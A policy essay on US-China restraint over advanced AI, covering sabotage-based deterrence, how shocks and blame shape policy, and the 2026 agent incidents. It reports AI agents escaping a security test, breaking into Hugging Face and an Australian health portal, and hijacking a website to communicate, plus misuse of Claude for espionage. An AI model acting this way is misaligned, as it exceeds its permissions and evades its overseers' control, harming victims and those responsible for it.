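In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain rivals that does not depend on goodwill. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back from trying to dominate the others through AI because it expects them to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort.

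Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like this already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want to make it more stable. States would say in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and allow some inspection to show that they were not seeking dominance.

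The main difficulty is knowing when to act. A missile launch is visible, but a bid for superintelligence may look like the training of an ordinary commercial model. Suppose a country's rivals train 20 large models a year, and its spies have a 5 percent chance of mistaking each one for such a bid. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64 percent.

The threat may also fail to convince anyone until very late. Suppose Beijing thinks an American project has a 30 percent chance of producing a lead that would do China 100 units of harm. Bombing the data centre would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by 15 units, but would carry a 10 percent risk of a war that would do 200 units of harm. That risk adds 20 units of expected harm, so Beijing would not attack. It would attack only once the project's chance of success had risen above 40 percent, and an American president who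 understood this could keep building until then.

Supporters can answer that deterrence does not have to be perfect. A president who thinks China might bomb a data centre has a reason to show that the project is harmless, and so may accept inspectors she would otherwise refuse. This incentive is the proposal's most attractive feature, but it works only if inspectors can tell a harmless project from a dangerous one.

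Sabotage also does little to prevent loss of control. Two states could each stay below the level that would provoke an attack and still build systems they could not control, and deterrence between governments would not stop those systems. According to VOA, Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than they are.

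The proposal also does not remove the need for stable relations, because states that plan to sabotage each other have a greater need than other states for a communication channel that survives a crisis. If an American training run fails, officials in Washington will want to know whether Chinese hackers caused it, and they will need someone in Beijing to call.

### Scoring relations between Washington and Beijing

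Channels for cooperation must be able to survive a crisis, and the economic channel between the United States and China has done so. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur about two weeks later, and Trump and Xi met within the month.

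The military channel failed the same test after Pelosi's visit, when high-level contacts took more than a year to resume. The condition is therefore partly met (medium confidence). Both sides' conduct is public, but it is uncertain how far the trade quarrel predicts their behaviour in an AI emergency.

The AI dialogue runs under the trade mechanism, so it is more likely to survive than if it ran under the two defence ministries. But this arrangement also ties it to a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If tariff negotiations collapsed and the incident channel still worked, the grade would rise. A large American arms sale to Taiwan would be a harder test, because Beijing has broken off talks over that issue before.

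## Shock events and who is blamed for them

A crisis can close communication channels between rivals, as happened after Pelosi's visit to Taipei, but it can also lead them to open new ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline eight months after they nearly went to war over Cuba. Some people who want restraint on AI therefore expect a frightening accident to bring about the restraint that warnings have not. Whether it does would depend partly on attribution, the public judgment of who or what caused the event.

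### How a shock changes policy

John Kingdon thought that governments act when three things that usually develop separately come together. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his view, officials must recognise a problem, experts must have a workable proposal, and the political mood must allow action. A disaster mainly helps officials recognise the problem. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska in 1989, Congress was deadlocked over rules for oil spills. Because proposals already existed, it could pass the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

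Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at nearly the same time. He called it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will change anything. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor et al., 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, lists what makes such an event more powerful: suddenness, severity, how people explain it, and the institutions that already deal with the subject.

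Many disasters produce only a few weeks of news coverage. Sometimes no proposal is ready, and the public loses interest before officials can write one. Sometimes the dispute is so bitter that each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues use this to explain why American school shootings get so much attention but lead to so few new laws. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that after a disaster some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it. After an AI accident, the company would probably blame a fault in one product, while its critics would blame the technology as a whole.

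Even a new law may change little, because legislators often give more money to existing programmes without asking why those programmes failed. A single event also seldom leads to reform, because experience with similar events usually has to build up first. A series of small AI accidents might therefore eventually matter more than any one of them.

If a serious AI accident happened tomorrow, governments would probably adopt measures they already have working models for, such as incident alerts and pre-release tests. A treaty limiting computing power would take much longer because the inspection methods are not ready, and public alarm might fade in the meantime.

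### Cuba, Chernobyl and COVID-19

| | Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Chernobyl, 1986 | COVID-19, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Deliberate moves by both governments | Reactor accident | A new virus; its origin is disputed |
| Blame | Each side blamed the other | The Soviet Union, at home and abroad | Washington and Beijing blamed each other |
| Proposals already available | Test ban talks since 1958; ideas for a direct line | Voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents | Binding health regulations from 2005 |
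| What followed | Hotline in June 1963, partial test ban in August | Notification convention after five months | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The two governments fixed this delay with the hotline, a teletype link that cost very little and gave neither side an advantage. The test ban was harder to agree on, because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests and the Soviets offered three. They settled by leaving underground tests out of the treaty and banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

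Each government blamed the other for the Cuban missile crisis, but both feared an accidental war and still signed the agreements. Kennedy and Khrushchev had seen how events could slip beyond their control, for example when a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. The crisis also intensified the arms race. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and Moscow quickly built up its long-range missiles in the following years.

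The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Gorbachev waited until 14 May to speak on television, when he accused Western governments of exploiting the disaster but also proposed an international system for prompt warnings. That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed account of the accident, although they played down the faults in the reactor's design. On 26 September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to report any nuclear accident likely to spread radiation across its borders. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines the year before. The superpowers cared most about nuclear weapons, and the convention leaves the reporting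 of accidents with them voluntary.

Officials in the United States and China blamed each other's countries for COVID-19. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". The same month, G7 foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement because the United States insisted on the name "Wuhan virus". Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization that summer, accusing it of deferring to Beijing. Biden reversed the decision, and Trump repeated it in 2025. That May, the organization's other members adopted a pandemic agreement, which China supported.

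Blame is only one of the differences between these cases. Relations between the superpowers were beginning to improve in 1986, whereas Washington and Beijing had been fighting a trade war for two years before the pandemic. Governments also gave up little by agreeing to the hotline and the nuclear convention. An open inquiry into the origin of the virus could have embarrassed China badly, so Beijing had a reason to resist it no matter who asked.

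The pandemic was also a different sort of event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it does not fit Birkland's definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. They still found that it profoundly affected what Congress and the *New York Times* discussed. Because the pandemic was a different sort of event, COVID-19 alone cannot show that blame prevents cooperation. Together, the three cases suggest that a shock leads to cooperation most easily when a cheap remedy is ready and both governments can accept it without admitting guilt.

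### Would blaming a rival make the response national?

One claim is that blaming a disaster on a rival would make joint restraint harder. People who think the disaster was an accident ask what went wrong and how to prevent it, while those who think a rival caused it on purpose ask how to stop the rival from doing it again. Their usual answers are punishment and strength. Leaders who already wanted to race gain an argument, and anyone who proposes joint restraint seems to be rewarding the attacker.

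Cuba is a partial counterexample to the claim, and the September 11 attacks partly fit it. Al-Qaeda was an enemy of many governments, so the attacks led to extensive cooperation between states as well as war. Blame for a shock divides the great powers when one of them is the culprit, but not in every case.

Survey experiments give some evidence about how the public would react. In *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin described attacks to respondents and varied the means, the damage, and how quickly and surely officials identified the attacker. Support for retaliation was high whatever the damage, but fell when officials identified the attacker late or were uncertain. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans were less willing to use force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. In experiments in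 the United States, Britain and Israel, Ryan Shandler and colleagues found that deadly cyberattacks increased support for military retaliation, largely by making people angry.

The studies differ on how much the damage matters, but together they suggest that a deadly attack with a quickly named culprit is the most dangerous combination. None compared an attack with an accident, although the claim depends on that comparison. They also asked members of the public about hypothetical events, and leaders who have secret intelligence and want to protect a trade truce may choose differently.

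### One disaster with four causes

Suppose an AI agent cuts off electricity in several American states for three days, and several hundred people die. Each row below gives a different cause for this same harm.

| Cause | Whom Americans blame | What they demand | What cooperation with China survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at an American company | The company, then officials who failed to supervise it | Compensation, compulsory testing, perhaps a shutdown | Nearly all of it |
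| Accident at a Chinese company | The company, and Beijing if it hid the facts | Compensation, access to records, sanctions | Alerts and technical exchanges, if Beijing is open |
| Deliberate Chinese attack | The Chinese government | Retaliation, stronger cyber forces, tighter chip controls | Crisis calls; possibly limits later |
| Unknown | Whomever they already distrusted | A culprit, and military readiness in the meantime | The crisis channel, under great strain |

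**An accident at home** would leave a president most free to act, because regulating an American company that had killed Americans would not look like appeasement. The US government would also have a reason to reassure other countries, as the Soviet government did after Chernobyl. But domestic rules alone would not create a joint limit with China. A president could punish the careless company and tell its competitors to go faster, so that the country did not fall behind while the company recovered. For the disaster to support a joint limit, the American and Chinese leaders would both have to believe that the same thing could happen in a Chinese laboratory.

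If the accident happened in China and harmed mainly Chinese people, Beijing might treat it as a domestic disaster, much like a flood. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says the country's emergency law divides a response into preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. A national standards committee has adopted a similar framework for AI. Officials could follow every step of that framework without informing Washington.

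**An accident in the rival state** could have different outcomes even if it begins with secrecy. Officials suppressed bad news at the start of both Chernobyl and COVID-19, but the Soviet government later explained much of what had happened, while China restricted foreign inquiries into the origin of the virus. In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 78 percent of Americans put at least a fair amount of blame for the spread of the virus on the Chinese government's early handling of it. Half wanted to hold China responsible even if economic relations suffered, and for most people these views did not depend on believing in a deliberate attack.

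After a deliberate attack, a president would find it very hard to share testing methods with Beijing, and American AI companies might win more military contracts and lighter rules. Restraint could still follow later, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but probably only if the retaliation frightened both sides. That is a dangerous way to reach an agreement. The outcome in 1962 was lucky, and historians can study it only because people survived the crisis.

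**An unknown cause** is the hardest case because people rely more on what they already believe. Suppose one of the president's advisers initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China attacked, and another thinks there is a 60 percent chance. Investigators then find evidence that is twice as likely after an attack as after an accident. The first adviser should move to 33 percent and the second to 75 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether it was probably an accident or an attack.

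If Hedgecock and Sukin are right, uncertainty may reduce public support for retaliation and so give investigators time. Officials have to use that time to talk to the other side. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and finds it "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no attack was under way. The two defence ministries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, but the Americans gave no details of any agreement. Melanie Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. She distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks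 using AI, but officials may not know which they are facing in the first hours.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models to run much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations worldwide, and that a few break-ins had succeeded. The company said with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Outsiders could not fully check this because Anthropic published little of the technical evidence. China routinely denies such accusations.

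This case gives some support to the idea that blaming a rival leads a country to treat a threat as a matter of national security. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, and much of the discussion was about how to defend American networks from China. But Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, cited the campaign as a reason to regulate AI immediately, so attributing it to China did not lead everyone to the same remedy.

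Relations between the two governments did not break down either. Trump and Xi had agreed on a trade truce two weeks earlier, and it held. The *Financial Times* reported that December that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a separate hacking campaign, to avoid endangering the truce. Leaders who want something from a rival can evidently overlook a lot of hostile activity. It also helped that nobody died and that governments expect to spy on each other. An attack that killed hundreds would be much harder to overlook.

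### The American accidents of 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the public did not learn whose it was until OpenAI named itself on 21 July, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The five-day gap did little damage, probably because it was short and the victim was a private firm.

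Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government Medicare portal, which holds health data. Australia is an American ally, so its government had little reason to suspect a hostile operation by the United States. If the same agent had entered a Chinese government health database, officials in Beijing might well have assumed at first that it was a hostile American operation.

In the United States, politicians mostly blamed the companies. Sentinel, a forecasting group, reports that House Democrats wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking for explanations, and that fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development. Sentinel's forecasters put the chance that the Senate would pause frontier AI before 2029 at about 5 percent without a treaty with China and 19 percent with one.

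Chinese reactions were more divided. Official channels on Weibo, a social media site, promoted the claim that OpenAI had lost control of its model and emphasised that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for help, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", though Hugging Face seems to have used it mainly to analyse the attack afterwards. In Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, Chinese experts argued that the case showed the value of open models and the futility of blocking technology, an argument Beijing had been making long before July.

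Other Chinese institutions treated the accidents as a general danger. The science ministry's newspaper covered the Hugging Face attack in neutral, technical terms. It asked how to detect such behaviour in time and stop groups of agents from making it worse.

The Ministry of State Security also published a warning about an earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' website and used it to communicate. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the ministry described a breach in the safety boundaries of AI. It also criticised the companies for not disclosing the problem promptly and said that similar activity had later appeared elsewhere. This is notable because an intelligence service could easily have presented the incident as American aggression.

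The comparison with 2025 gives the attribution claim limited support. After the espionage campaign, many Americans wanted better defences against China, and after the accidents of 2026, they mostly wanted American companies to change. Blame therefore seems to affect whom people ask to change, but it does not seem to have determined whether the two governments would cooperate, since they kept talking after both the campaign and the accidents.

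Another accusation that autumn supports the same conclusion. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge the next day and threatened countermeasures, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the two governments held their first round of AI talks under the new dialogue. However, the alleged copying killed no one, so this case is weak evidence of how they would behave after the blackout described above.

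### Did the accidents cause the diplomacy?

The Hugging Face attack and the German incident cannot have started the US-China dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold it, two months before the Hugging Face attack. The German incident had begun by then or soon afterwards, but the public did not yet know about it.

The incident channel is a more likely result. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, soon after the summer's accidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced the plan before the two leaders met. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems without permission, which is roughly what had just happened.

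Bessent gave a different explanation. He said China had become more willing to talk because it had recognized the risks of its own technology: "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" (The News International, *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*). He is an interested party, and he may have preferred to say that Beijing had to change its mind rather than that American companies had caused alarm. Shortly before the September summit, ChinaTalk judged that Beijing understood the cyber threat but did not yet feel much urgency.

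The accidents probably helped determine what the two sides discussed first, and they may have made it easier for Bessent to defend the proposal at home. But there is no good evidence that either president would have refused a channel without the accidents. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) describes the channel's purpose as reporting incidents that could affect national security.

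### Why waiting for a shock is a poor plan

Some advocates of restraint think leaders will act only after a disaster, and that the best course is to prepare and wait. One objection is that the disaster may come too late. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would leave institutions much less time to adapt, and want governments to write emergency plans for loss of control beforehand.

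Preparing controls before a shock makes them more likely to be working in time. Suppose AI becomes capable of catastrophe in three years, each year brings a 40 percent chance of a shock large enough to make governments act, and they need two years to turn public alarm into working controls. Only a shock in the first year would come early enough, so the chance of success is 40 percent. If officials had already prepared the controls and needed only one year, a shock in either of the first two years would be early enough, and the chance would rise to 64 percent. That would still leave a 36 percent chance that no shock came in time.

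A shock may also be too small to change what leaders want. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point with a model of two developers racing to build AI as capable as people. If winning is worth 20, losing is worth 0, and either outcome carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −100 to each side, the winner can expect 10 and the loser −10, a difference of 20. If an accident then persuades both that a disaster would be worth −200, the winner can expect 0 and the loser −20. The difference is still 20, so each has as much reason to win as before.

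The accident could also speed up the race. If each developer believes that its own system carries a 10 percent risk and its rival's carries 20 percent, the difference in value between winning and losing rises from 30 at the lower level of harm to 40 at the higher one. Each then sees the danger as a reason to get there first. Clayton makes a similar argument, that coming second would increase the risks.

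The result assumes that somebody will always finish the race. In the earlier example of two fearful leaders, both could hold back, and the more they feared the technology, the less confidence they needed in each other to do so. A shock is therefore more useful when joint restraint is already a real option, which is another reason to develop inspection methods beforehand. The paper acknowledges that a severe enough shock might change the incentives by leading governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

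A shock may also go unnoticed or be misunderstood. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal testing body has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Lee and Hedlin think China has more power over its companies but has divided the work among many agencies. In either the United States or China, news of an important near miss inside a laboratory might never reach the leader who needed to know.

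*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that fear of losing control can move governments to act without a disaster. It cites the public warnings of 2023, which were followed by the Bletchley Declaration and the first government AI safety institutes. Those steps show that governments can take modest action without a shock. But they cost very little, and the American institute's small budget suggests that fear had only a limited effect on Washington. The paper's case for a moratorium depends on leaders coming to fear a loss of control much more than they have so far.

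### Scoring AI

This condition is met only if leaders treat a shock as a danger to everyone, and American leaders have not (medium confidence). Trump made his "hoax" remark after the summer's accidents, and later spoke of a single misbehaving company. His administration has come closest to treating the accidents as a general problem in the September accord's line on unintended hacking. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in Shenzhen he called AI almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that needed care, and said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of it.

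The Chinese side is harder to judge. The Ministry of State Security described the agents' behaviour as a danger in AI itself, and it would be unlikely to publish such a warning against Xi's wishes. But Xi has not publicly connected the accidents to his own calls for human control. He made his Shanghai speech a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so he was probably not responding to it.

The condition as a whole is therefore not met (low confidence). The grade would rise to partly met if a public or leaked record showed that Xi had ordered precautions in Chinese laboratories because of what happened at OpenAI. It would also rise if Trump restricted every American developer after one company's accident, on the grounds that any of their systems could have done the same.
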